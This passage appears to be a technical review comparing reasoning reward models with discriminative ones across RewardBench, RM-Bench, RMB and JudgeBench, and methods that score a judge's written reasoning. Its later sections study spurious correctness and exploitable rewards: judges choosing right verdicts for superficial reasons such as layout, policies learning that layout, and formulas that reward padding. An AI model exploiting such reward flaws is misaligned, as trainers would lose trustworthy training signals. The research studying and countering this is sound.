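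There is also evidence that the content of demonstrations matters in judging. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained other 8-billion-parameter judges on traces that gpt-oss-120b wrote at lower reasoning effort. The judge trained on the lowest-effort traces wrote traces averaging 43 tokens and reached an agreement of 79.88, compared with 85.99 for RL-only training and 89.34 for the judge trained on high-effort traces. If demonstrations taught only format, the short ones should have worked about as well as the long ones. The low-effort judge had less data, about 125,000 examples instead of 164,000, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than nine points. The paper also reports 85.99 for the judge trained on medium-effort traces, which may be a coincidence or a copying error in one of the two figures.

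### Choosing between the options

The decision depends mostly on whether the starting model already reasons at length and whether a good teacher is available. A good teacher is one that, without having seen the labels, agrees with them clearly more often than the starting model does. Developers can check this by having both models judge a few hundred labelled comparisons.

| Starting model | Good teacher | No good teacher |
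|---|---|---|
| Does not reason at length | Warm up on the teacher's traces, then use reinforcement learning | Switch to a model that reasons, or warm up on a few examples of the format, then use reinforcement learning |
| Already reasons at length | Train an RL-only version first, and add a warm-up if it improves held-out accuracy | Use reinforcement learning alone |

The case for a warm-up is strongest when the teacher also produced the labels, and weakest when the labels reflect a particular group's taste that the teacher has never learned. The advice to use only a few format examples is the least certain, because it relies on maths results from a single small model. If the reward depends on the structure of the trace as well as the verdict, even a model that already reasons will probably need some demonstrations of that structure.

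## Measuring accuracy against discriminative reward models

A reasoning reward model takes more compute to run than a discriminative one, so most developers would want it to be more accurate. It usually is when both kinds start from the same language model and learn from the same few thousand labels, most clearly in mathematics. Results against published discriminative models are mixed. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter model that learned from 26 million comparisons, outscores RM-R1, J1 and DeepSeek-GRM on every benchmark they share.

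### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A reward model's accuracy can depend more on the language model it starts from than on its design. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Bradley-Terry reward models from several language models on the same 26 million comparisons. The one based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.8% on RM-Bench, and the one based on Qwen3 8B scored 82.6%. That difference is larger than most gains that papers credit to reasoning. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that discriminative models based on Qwen2.5 7B judged mathematics better than ones based on Llama 3.1 70B. A Qwen-based reasoning model could therefore beat a Llama-based discriminative model at judging mathematics even if the reasoning contributed nothing.

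The two reward models should also learn from the same information. This is harder than giving them the same labels, because a scalar head cannot use a teacher's reasoning traces.

Answer order also affects the scores. Liu, Zeng and colleagues list 42.0% on JudgeBench for the 8-billion-parameter version of J1 and 67.6% for their own smallest Skywork model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. But J1 had to be right in both answer orders, while the Skywork model scores each answer separately, so order doesn't affect its result. The real difference is therefore smaller than the two percentages suggest.

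Compute is the hardest thing to equalise. Few papers try, although a developer could use the compute needed for long reasoning traces or voting on a larger discriminative model instead.

Even the method of averaging can shift a result by several points. Of the 1,327 prompts in RM-Bench, 529 are maths problems. Hong and colleagues weight every prompt equally, so maths makes up 40% of Think-RM's score. It makes up only 25% of RM-R1's score, because Chen and colleagues weight the four subject areas equally. Weighting the areas equally would lower Think-RM's score from 75.06% to 71.2%. The difference in weighting probably also explains much of the gap between two RM-Bench scores reported for INF-ORM-70B, a discriminative model based on Llama 3.1 70B: 70.9% from Chen and colleagues and 75.4% from Liu, Zeng and colleagues. Weighting Chen and colleagues' subject scores by number of prompts raises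 their figure to 73.9%.

### What the benchmarks test

| Benchmark | Material | What counts as correct | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs: chat, hard chat, safety, reasoning | Preferring the labelled answer | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts: factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, focus, ties | Ranking one good answer above three bad ones, except on ties | 25% |
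| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts: chat, safety, maths, code | Preferring the right answer, at three levels of misleading style | 50% |
| RMB | 25,845 comparisons: 37 helpfulness and 12 harmlessness scenarios | Preferring the labelled answer in a pair, or ranking it above a whole list | 50% for pairs, lower for lists |
| JudgeBench | Hard pairs: knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding | Preferring the right answer, in both orders in some papers | 50% or 25% |

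*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark of this kind. It takes many of its pairs from older chatbot tests and adds trick questions, correct and buggy versions of code, and requests that a model should or should not refuse. High scores on it are now weak evidence that a reward model is good. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that moving from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench did not reliably bring gains elsewhere. Sixteen of the top 20 models shared a starting model or had very similar training data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation, among top models, between RewardBench scores and the quality of the policies trained with them.

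RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can judge an answer's substance separately from its presentation. The correct answer is more detailed and better formatted than the wrong one in the easy setting, and less so in the hard setting. A model that mostly rewards presentation does well in the easy setting but scores below 50% in the hard one.

RewardBench 2 is harder partly because the model must pick the good answer out of four. If a model ranked the good answer above each bad one 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would pick the good answer only $0.9^3$, or about 73%, of the time. The ties questions have several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. The model should rank every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should exceed the spread among the correct answers. The overall score weights the six subject areas equally,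 although the one on precise instructions has only 160 prompts. A model that gets about half of those prompts right has a standard error of about 4 points in that area.

Not all the labels record correctness. Malik and colleagues, for example, classify RMB as measuring agreement with human or AI judges. JudgeBench depends least on taste, and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes it as a test of deep judgment and logical reasoning.

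### Models with the same start and the same labels

In one of the better-controlled comparisons, Hong and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct once as Think-RM and once as a Bradley-Terry model, using the same 6,000 preference pairs from HelpSteer2.

| Test | Bradley-Terry | Think-RM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, held out | 75.57% | 81.53% | +6.0 |
| HelpSteer3 | 71.88% | 73.28% | +1.4 |
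| RewardBench | 78.07% | 86.35% | +8.3 |
| RM-Bench | 68.27% | 75.06% | +6.8 |

Maths accounts for 5.1 of the 6.8 points gained on RM-Bench. Accuracy there rose from 59.48% to 72.25%, while accuracy on code rose only from 53.90% to 54.68%, still close to guessing. On HelpSteer3, however, Think-RM gained 7.4 points on coding comparisons, while the differences in the other three categories were 0, −0.3 and −1.7. HelpSteer3's coding comparisons come with annotators' preferences, whereas those in RM-Bench depend on finding a bug. Think-RM may therefore have learned what people like in an answer about code without getting better at checking code. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* makes the related argument that rewarding only correct verdicts does not teach a judge a reliable notion of correct code.

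RewardBench is an exception to the pattern. Think-RM's largest gains there were on hard chat (11.0 points) and safety (10.0), and it gained only 4.5 on reasoning. Long reasoning probably doesn't explain the safety result, because a generative model fine-tuned on short human justifications scored 87.97% on safety, above Think-RM. The Bradley-Terry model scored 76.35%, slightly below the untrained language model's 77.23%, so the generative models may have kept more of the language model's existing ability to judge safety.

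The comparison also favors Think-RM. Hong and colleagues attribute the Bradley-Terry model's weak results to the small training set. Their filter made that set smaller than it had to be, because the Bradley-Terry model needs no traces and could have used all 10,000 original comparisons. Think-RM also learned from the traces of QwQ-32B, a model four times its size.

The result changes when the discriminative model is trained on more data. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an older discriminative model built from the same Llama model, was trained on about 80,000 comparisons, roughly thirteen times as many as Think-RM. Chen and colleagues report that it scored 92.5% on RewardBench, six points above Think-RM. On RM-Bench it scored 70.1%, against 71.2% for Think-RM, averaged the same way.

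Other matched results also favour generative models. Wang and colleagues report that GRAM-R² scored 10.1 points higher than a discriminative model on RM-Bench. A version trained without reasoning scored 5.3 points lower than the full one, so reasoning may account for only about half of that difference. *RRC* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment in which both kinds of reward model started from Llama 3.2 3B and used the same labels. The generative model was clearly better at ranking answers, but only marginally better as a source of scores for reinforcement learning.

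### Published models of different sizes

Most headline claims come from comparing finished models that differ in almost every respect. In RM-R1's main results, the two 32-billion-parameter versions average 81.2% and 81.5% across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. The best discriminative model in that comparison, INF-ORM-70B, averages 78.8%, but it leads on RewardBench with 95.1%, against 91.4% and 90.9% for the two RM-R1 models.

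The comparison depends heavily on model size. The better 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 averages 73.9%, well below the 77.5% of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The two are level on RM-Bench, where RM-R1's lead in maths makes up for worse results on chat and safety, but RM-R1 trails on the other two benchmarks. Chen and colleagues found that larger models gained more from their training, so the 32-billion-parameter results are a poor guide for a team that can only run a small reward model.

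The large versions' advantage comes mostly from maths and code. On RM-Bench, the DeepSeek-distilled 32-billion-parameter version scores 91.8% in maths and 74.1% in code, compared with 65.6% and 56.8% for INF-ORM-70B. On safety the two are almost equal, at 95.4% and 94.8%. Maths and code account for 10.9 points of the 13.0-point gap between their overall scores.

When the same results are split by difficulty, INF-ORM-70B scores slightly higher than RM-R1 in the easy setting (91.8% against 89.5%) but much lower in the hard setting, where style favours the wrong answer (44.8% against 76.7%). This fits the idea that working out a solution makes a judge less likely to be swayed by presentation. It may also explain why INF-ORM-70B beats RM-R1 on RewardBench's reasoning questions (99.1% against 96.8%), which do not systematically set style against correctness.

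Resistance to style does not require a written trace, however. The Llama-based 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 86.5% in the hard setting. Its training used only the Bradley-Terry loss. What distinguished it was the data, which the team curated in two stages:

1. Human annotators checked labels, with search engines, code execution and language models to help them. Language models then labelled similar comparisons, with the human-checked ones as examples. Over eight rounds this produced about a million comparisons, with new ones chosen to resemble those that the current reward model got wrong.
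2. Reward models from the first stage filtered tens of millions of further comparisons, and language models relabelled doubtful ones.

Curating the data mattered as well as the amount. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons did not improve the initial model. A model trained on about 290,000 curated comparisons, 1.8% of the 16 million then available, outperformed the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

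The finished model scores 96.4% on RewardBench, 92.8% on RM-Bench and 86.4% on RMB. The best RM-R1 results on those benchmarks are 91.4%, 83.9% and 73.0%. Part of the gap on RM-Bench may come from differences in averaging, since weighting by prompt would raise RM-R1's score to 88.2%, which is still below 92.8%. These differences do not affect the 13-point gap on RMB.

In July 2025, Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared their reward models with general-purpose reasoning models, which had no special training as judges. The reasoning models still led on JudgeBench.

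| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Reasoning | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 76.6% | 89.3% | 75.5% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 82.7% | 92.9% | 78.8% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 87.5% | 89.8% | 100% | 86.2% |

The discriminative model was much more accurate on knowledge questions, where reasoning helps less because a judge either knows the fact or doesn't. The reasoning models were much more accurate on logical reasoning and coding. The gap in maths was surprisingly small. The general-purpose models in this comparison are now old, so the size of their lead is weak evidence of what current ones could do.

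### Scores on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 is a better test of published models than the original because about 70% of its prompts are real, previously unreleased user requests. Malik and colleagues' published standings cover models up to about July 2025, and RM-R1, Think-RM and J1 are not among the leaders they list. The score for CE-RM, Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, comes from Wizwand's *Reward Modeling on RewardBench 2 (test)*, which collects results from papers and is less dependable than the papers themselves.

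| Model | Kind | Date of score | Overall | Maths | Precise instructions | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Discriminative | July 2025 | 84.1% | 77.6% | 66.3% | 98.4% |
| LMUnit, Qwen2.5 72B | Generative | Mid-2025 | 82.1% | 72.7% | 54.4% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General-purpose, prompted | Mid-2025 | 79.5% | 89.8% | 61.9% | 80.5% |
| INF-ORM-70B | Discriminative | Mid-2025 | 76.5% | 69.9% | 41.9% | 90.3% |
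| CE-RM, Qwen3 4B | Reasoning | January 2026 | 76.3% | – | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | Discriminative | July 2025 | 75.5% | 73.2% | 46.3% | 96.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, scored 12 points higher than the best discriminative model in maths but 18 points lower on focus, which tests whether an answer stays on topic. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts for each generative model, one to pick the best of four answers and one to rate each answer separately. They reported the better result, which gives generative models a small advantage.

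The scores of the two Qwen3 4B models differ by less than a point, although CE-RM learned from about 12,000 comparisons and the Skywork model from 26 million. If the January figure is right, reasoning traces from a much larger teacher made up for having about two thousand times fewer labels. That matters most to developers who have little data, for example in a specialised field.

RewardBench 2 scores are not always comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes the ties questions and sets aside 100 prompts from each remaining category to develop its method. This leaves only 60 prompts on precise instructions and 83 on maths for testing.

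### Whether reasoning or the output format makes the difference

Comparing RM-R1 with answer-only reward models shows how much of its accuracy comes from reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained two answer-only models from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as RM-R1, one on the 8,700 warm-up comparisons and the other on the full training set.

| Training data | Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
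|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,700 comparisons | Answer-only | 88.8% | 74.8% | 66.9% | 76.6% |
| 8,700 comparisons | Reasoning, warm-up only | 89.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% | 79.2% |
| All comparisons | Answer-only | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% | 77.4% |
| All comparisons | RM-R1 | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% | 81.2% |

On average, reasoning added 2.6 points with the small training set and 3.8 points with the full one. The smaller experiment isolates the effect of reasoning better, because both models went through supervised fine-tuning and only the traces differed. In the larger experiment, RM-R1 also had reinforcement learning.

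Reasoning accounts for less than half of RM-R1's lead over INF-ORM-70B on RM-Bench. The answer-only model already beat INF-ORM-70B by 4.5 points, quite possibly because of the Qwen starting model, and reasoning added another 3.7. The answer-only model's average across the three benchmarks, 77.4%, was below INF-ORM-70B's, so writing a verdict as text gives no general advantage over outputting a score.

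The gain from reasoning was largest on RMB, at 7.1 points, although RMB consists of everyday requests rather than difficult problems. Thinking longer can explain only part of this gain. RMB measures agreement with judges, and RM-R1's traces came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, so the traces may have taught it what capable AI models tend to prefer. An answer-only model trained on those two teachers' verdicts, without their traces, would help test this, but Chen and colleagues did not include one.

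Liu, Yu and colleagues found a similar benefit in judges trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b. Among fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter pairwise judges, the one that reasoned was right 94.8% of the time and the answer-only one 90.0%, so reasoning removed about half of the errors. However, the judgments counted as correct in this comparison also came from gpt-oss-120b.

Writing some text before the verdict is not enough to make a reward model more accurate than a discriminative one. The Llama model that Hong and colleagues fine-tuned on QwQ-32B's short final explanations did about as well as the Bradley-Terry model on RM-Bench and RewardBench. It did better only when it was fine-tuned on QwQ-32B's long reasoning.

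### Writing and rephrased requests

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models adjust to what a particular user wants, whereas most benchmarks assume that one answer is better for everyone. They built 1,097 sets of four answers to the same request in different styles. For a question about armed robbery, for instance, one answer is a terse legal definition and another is a chatty explanation for teenagers. They wrote a prompt to suit each answer and two paraphrases of each prompt. A model is consistent if it ranks the four answers identically under all three wordings.

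They tested 24 model configurations in May 2026 and found that discriminative models best combined accuracy with consistency.

| Model and method | Pairwise accuracy | On writing | On reasoning | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B (discriminative) | 70.0% | 67.7% | 65.9% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, ranks all four answers | 69.8% | 65.6% | 70.6% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, probability of "yes" | 66.8% | 62.4% | 65.7% | 34.6% |
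| Qwen3 235B, scores each answer from 1 to 10 | 58.1% | 51.2% | 54.3% | 40.0% |

The generative models fell behind on writing. Zhou and Li suggest that length is one cause, because the writing samples average 1,454 tokens and vary more in surface features. Even so, the most accurate generative configuration, Qwen3 235B ranking all four answers together, was only 2.1 points behind the discriminative model on writing and was 4.8 points ahead on reasoning. Zhou and Li made sure that the answers to the reasoning questions were correct, so these questions test for a preferred style of explanation.

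Two features of the scoring may make the generative models look worse than they are. Whole-number scores often tie, and a tie counts as an error. This is presumably why Llama 3.1 8B got only 30.0% when it scored answers one at a time, well below the 50% expected from random choice. The sharpest drops on writing also occur with this method, so ties may explain some of them, rather than a preference for the wrong style. For the models that rank all four answers, Zhou and Li shuffled the answers before each judgment, so a low consistency score can come from position bias as well as from the change of wording.

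The larger limitation is that none of the generative models in the study was trained to reason before giving a verdict. Zhou and Li used general-purpose models, which they either prompted for a judgment or scored by token probability. It is unknown whether a model like RM-R1 would have the same weakness. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) gives slightly more direct evidence because it includes some fine-tuned generative reward models. Discriminative models lead overall on its long answers too, but generative models do better on its reasoning questions, where most discriminative models reach only about 70% accuracy.

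### Overlap between training data and benchmarks

A reward model can score well because it was trained on the test material. Chen and colleagues mark several rival models' RewardBench scores as possibly contaminated, including those of the older Skywork models. However, about three quarters of RM-R1's training data comes from the second version of the Skywork collection. The researchers removed the part with the stray formatting marker, but if benchmark material remains elsewhere in the collection, RM-R1 benefits from it too.

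Skywork-Reward-V2 raises the same concern on a larger scale, since its data comes from more than 40 public sources. Its lead on RewardBench 2, where most prompts were unreleased, suggests that memorised prompts are not the main reason for its high scores. The Qwen3 8B version also had the highest pairwise accuracy on RMGAP, which appeared ten months after the model. However, the Llama 8B version beat the Qwen3 8B version by 10.2 points on RM-Bench and 5.9 on RewardBench 2, but trailed it by 2.0 on RMGAP. Some of the Llama version's lead on the two older benchmarks could come from familiarity with them, or the Llama version could be worse at matching answers to a requested style.

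Reasoning models have an additional way to benefit from test problems that their starting model has already learned to solve. RM-Bench reuses prompts from existing tests of language models. If the starting model has learned the solution to a maths problem, the reward model can write that solution in its trace and compare both answers with it, even if it has never seen the preference pair. A scalar head may draw on the same memory, but it cannot write the solution out. The DeepSeek-distilled versions of RM-R1 are the most exposed to this problem because of their extensive earlier training in reasoning, and they also have the largest gains in maths.

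Searching only for identical pairs would miss this kind of overlap. It is more useful to search all the training data for matching prompts and solutions, including the starting model's data where it is public, and then report accuracy with the matches removed. To prevent overlap, Malik and colleagues screened their prompts against twenty common evaluations. They also found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less for other developers' reward models than for their own, which suggests that some developers may have optimised for the first version.

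### Gains by type of comparison and type of task

The table gives differences in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the reasoning model did better. The columns for maths, code, chat and safety refer to RM-Bench. Different averaging methods may exaggerate the RM-Bench difference in the last row.

| Comparison | Maths | Code | Chat | Safety | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
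| Same start and labels: Think-RM and Bradley-Terry, 8B | +12.8 | +0.8 | +5.3 | +3.2 | +6.8 | +8.3 | – |
| Same start and labels: RM-R1 and answer-only, 32B | – | – | – | – | +3.7 | +0.5 | +7.1 |
| GRAM-R² and a discriminative model | – | – | – | – | +10.1 | – | – |
| Published models: RM-R1 7B and Skywork-Reward 8B | +6.4 | +0.1 | −2.9 | −3.1 | +0.1 | −7.3 | −2.9 |
| Published models: RM-R1 32B and INF-ORM-70B | +14.6 | +10.0 | +9.0 | −0.9 | +8.2 | −3.7 | +2.5 |
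| Published models: RM-R1 32B, DeepSeek-distilled, and INF-ORM-70B | +26.2 | +17.3 | +7.9 | +0.6 | +13.0 | −4.2 | −0.7 |
| Published models: RM-R1 32B and Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | – | – | – | – | −13.7 | −5.0 | −13.4 |

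## Checking whether the written reasoning supports the verdict

Static accuracy measures only whether the verdict is correct, so a reward model that rejects an answer for its decisive flaw scores the same as one that rejects it because of the other answer's layout. A policy trained with the second model can easily learn to produce that layout. In January and February 2026, three research groups published ways to score the written reasoning as well and to use that score in training.

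### How poor reasoning earns the full reward

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives an example in which a user asks for ads for a product called Tips. The ads should say that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and the user sets a limit of 100, which the annotators took to mean characters. Answer A has four slogans with hashtags. Three of the four exceed 100 characters if hashtags count. Answer B has three short, labelled options that all name Tips. The human experts preferred B. They noted that A never names the product, uses hashtags that don't suit an ad, and breaks the limit, while B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

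OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 checked the length of the ads and noted that B omitted the name. o3-mini praised B's emojis, labels and heading, which states that the ads are under 100 characters, but it did not check their length.

A reward based only on the verdict gives both traces a score of 1, so reinforcement learning makes both more likely. The reasons o3-mini gave led to the right verdict because the better answer was also better presented, which is common in preference data. Even if presentation were unrelated to quality, a trace that relied on it would be right about half the time.

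The earlier model of how a warm-up helps also shows how much this matters. With $h$ again the chance that the judge reasons soundly, and $a_1$ and $a_0$ its accuracy when it does and doesn't, the share of its right verdicts that rest on unsound reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-h)\,a_0}{h\,a_1+(1-h)\,a_0}$$

With $h=0.6$, $a_1=0.95$ and $a_0=0.6$, this share is 30%. For a maths problem with an open-ended answer, $a_0$ might be 0.02, and the share falls to 1.4%.

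Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that models rarely reached the right answer to maths problems through invalid reasoning. Flawed reasoning was more common behind right verdicts on comparisons from HelpSteer3, where the team checked each judge's main arguments against the annotators' explanations of their preferences. Flawed arguments accompanied 26% of right verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-distilled RM-R1. Wrong verdicts nearly always came with flawed arguments, so a reward based only on the verdict errs mostly by rewarding bad reasoning.

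### Rationale consistency and spurious correctness

The Qwen team's measure, rationale consistency, is the share of the human experts' reasons that the model also gives. For comparison $k$, let $H_k$ be the experts' reasons and let $s_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, be how well the model's reason $j$ covers the experts' reason $i$. Then

$$\mathrm{RC}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|H_k|}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

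where $\pi$ pairs the two lists one to one, so that a single vague reason can't count several times. On the Tips comparison, o3 covers three of the four reasons and scores 0.75, while o3-mini scores 0.

The team applied this to 1,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons. GPT-5 split the experts' comments into separate points and dropped vague ones, each judge listed its five most important reasons, and a Qwen3 model matched those reasons to the experts' points. GPT-5 was told to keep only criticisms, which lowers scores because a judge gets no credit for noticing a real strength unless the experts also criticised the other answer for lacking it. The limit of five reasons also lowers scores, since some comparisons have six or seven expert reasons.

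Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, define spurious correctness as the share of right verdicts whose trace misses the reference reason:

$$\mathrm{SC}=\frac{\sum_k \mathbf 1(v_k=l_k \text{ and } m_k=0)}{\sum_k \mathbf 1(v_k=l_k)}$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if the trace captures the decisive reason in a reference explanation and 0 otherwise. If the decisive reasons in the reference for the Tips comparison are the missing name and the limit, o3's verdict passes and o3-mini's counts as spurious. Multiplying accuracy by $1-\mathrm{SC}$ gives what the paper calls the fidelity score, the share of all comparisons on which both the verdict and the reason are right.

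Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references. For HelpSteer3, it merged several annotators' comments into one explanation. RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference (a benchmark of human preferences) have only labels, so it was given the label and explained why the preferred answer was better. It also checked whether each trace matched its reference, with instructions to reject vague reasons.

### Scores before and after verdict-only training

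*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* finds that accuracy and rationale consistency usually rise together across 19 recent models, with some large exceptions. o3-mini is about as accurate as o3, but its consistency is almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash matches Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy but falls well behind on consistency. The best models score only about 0.4 on consistency, though the practical maximum is probably well below 1, because experts who agree on a verdict may also list different reasons.

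Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 ranges from 5.6% for Gemini 3 Pro to 59.0% for RRM-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning reward model. The rate is usually lower when models reason at length first. It falls from 20.5% to 11.7% for GPT-5 and from 44.8% to 34.9% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, but rises from 24.9% to 29.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Among the 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1, the rate is 32.9% for the one with a warm-up on traces from Claude and o3, and 50.7% for the DeepSeek-distilled one, whose only training on judging was reinforcement learning. The warm-up may have taught the model to give better reasons, but the two versions also had different starting models and prompts.

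Lai and colleagues trained each of two Qwen3 models twice on the same comparisons. One run rewarded the verdict alone, and the other used their method, R-Align, which rewards a correct verdict only if the reasoning also matches the reference. Each cell gives accuracy, then spurious correctness.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 72.9% / 45.8% | 82.7% / 24.6% | 62.2% / 45.2% |
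| 8B, verdict-only | 72.9% / 44.6% | 89.2% / 25.9% | 63.7% / 47.4% |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% / 34.6% | 89.8% / 21.7% | 63.6% / 34.9% |
| 14B, before training | 74.1% / 40.0% | 87.9% / 20.1% | 65.2% / 36.9% |
| 14B, verdict-only | 75.5% / 46.9% | 88.1% / 29.0% | 65.7% / 45.7% |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% / 29.2% | 92.0% / 14.6% | 65.7% / 26.9% |

Verdict-only training clearly made the 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning worse. The model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose by 1.4 points, but the share of comparisons it judged correctly for the same reason as the reference fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that share stayed about the same. On RewardBench 2, the smaller model's accuracy rose by 6.5 points, and most of the additional correct verdicts came with reasons that matched the reference. The paper concludes that verdict-only training encourages superficial judging, but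 the results support this much better for the larger model than for the smaller one.

The Qwen team also found that verdict-only training lowered rationale consistency, from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators. The share of listed reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The team argues that the model drops careful checking because it adds little to the verdict reward, and relies instead on simpler cues that predict the label almost as well.

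### Rewards for the reasoning

The Qwen team's remedy is to multiply the verdict reward by a reward for the reasons:

$$R=\mathbf 1(v=l)\times\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k}P_k\,\mathbf 1(k\text{-th reason matches})$$

where $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match an expert's. If a judge chooses B in the Tips comparison and lists three matching reasons first, the reward is 0.75. If the same three reasons come second, third and fifth, with filler in between, it is 0.44. The judge therefore learns to put important reasons first. Filler at the end costs nothing, so the formula leaves some incentive to keep adding reasons in case one matches.

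R-Align is stricter and simpler, giving a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and the trace matches the reference, and 0 otherwise. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b checks the match during training because calling Gemini 3 Pro so often would cost too much. Wang and colleagues instead give a right verdict a reward of 1, plus a bonus of $\lambda$ if the main arguments behind it overlap enough with a human critique. A wrong verdict earns 0.

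Suppose a judge produces eight traces for the Tips comparison. Four choose A, three choose B for its layout, and one chooses B because of the missing name and the limit. Under GRPO, the advantages would be:

| Traces | Verdict-only | Multiplied, or both required | Bonus with $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that choose A | −0.94 | −0.35 | −0.90 |
| Three that choose B for its layout | +0.94 | −0.35 | +0.70 |
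| One that chooses B for the experts' reasons | +0.94 | +2.47 | +1.50 |

With the bonus, training still reinforces the layout traces here, but less strongly. With $\lambda=0.5$, it discourages these traces only when the group has more than twice as many well-reasoned right verdicts as wrong ones. Multiplying discourages them as much as wrong verdicts, but if no trace in the group gives a matching reason, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing about which answer is better. Unlike a verdict-only reward, both designs provide a signal when all eight verdicts are right.

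All three groups give no credit for good reasoning when the verdict is wrong. When the Qwen team rewarded only the reasoning, the model gave verdicts that contradicted it. Wang and colleagues tried giving the bonus for good reasoning after wrong verdicts too, and the quality of the critiques stopped improving later in training.

The Qwen team's 30-billion-parameter model scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench. The paper reports gains of 3 and 7 points over verdict-only training, but its scores show gains of 2.2 and 6.3 points for this model and 3.1 and 9.1 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. The comparison is well controlled, since only the reward differed, but the new reward also used information from the experts' comments that the verdict-only model never received. Rationale consistency rose to 0.37 on HelpSteer3 but only to 0.25 on creative writing, barely above the untrained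 model's score.

Few datasets include human critiques. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small scalar model to predict the bonus for comparisons without them, and kept updating it because the judge's critiques changed during training. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed was worse than giving none. Adding the bonus raised their 7-billion-parameter judge's average over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, which is not the mean of the seven scores it lists.

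Two papers from November 2026 try to make such rewards harder to exploit. *RightDiff* also multiplies the two rewards, but if the reference has four points, it counts only the judge's first four claims, which removes the incentive to pad. Its judge must also mark each difference between the answers as material or immaterial, and emojis would normally be immaterial. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* deals with judges that choose good criteria but favour the same answer on all of them. Such a judge might rate B higher on "play in advance", even though B leaves it out, because it rated B higher overall. A second model decides each criterion without being given the overall verdict, so a judge that marks criteria this way can lose part of its reward.

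An outside retest found little benefit from the early methods. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained judges from two starting models and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Verdict and rationale consistency | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Verdict and similarity to human critiques | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| *EnGRICH* | 69.2% | 70.3% |

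The rationale-consistency judges trained only on the 12,000 comparisons with human critiques, while the others, including the critique-similarity judges, used 60,000, so a tie is a respectable result. In Li and colleagues' own method, a second model writes a checklist for each comparison and marks each point as covered, missing or misstated. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ points in those categories, the reasoning score is $2m/(2m+u+2e)$. A trace that covers three of the four Tips points scores 0.86 if it omits the fourth and 0.75 if it gets the fourth wrong. When every verdict in a group is wrong, the judge also gets another attempt with the marked checklist, but without the label. The extra attempt accounts for some of the gain, so the table does not show the effect of a better reasoning reward alone.

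### Policies trained with R-Align

Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with each of two existing reward models of nearly equal accuracy. RRM-32B scored 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 88.5% on RewardBench 2 and 65.1% on PPE Preference, while an ordinary Qwen3 14B scored 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2% on the same benchmarks. The policy received +1 when the reward model preferred its answer to another model's and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3 14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

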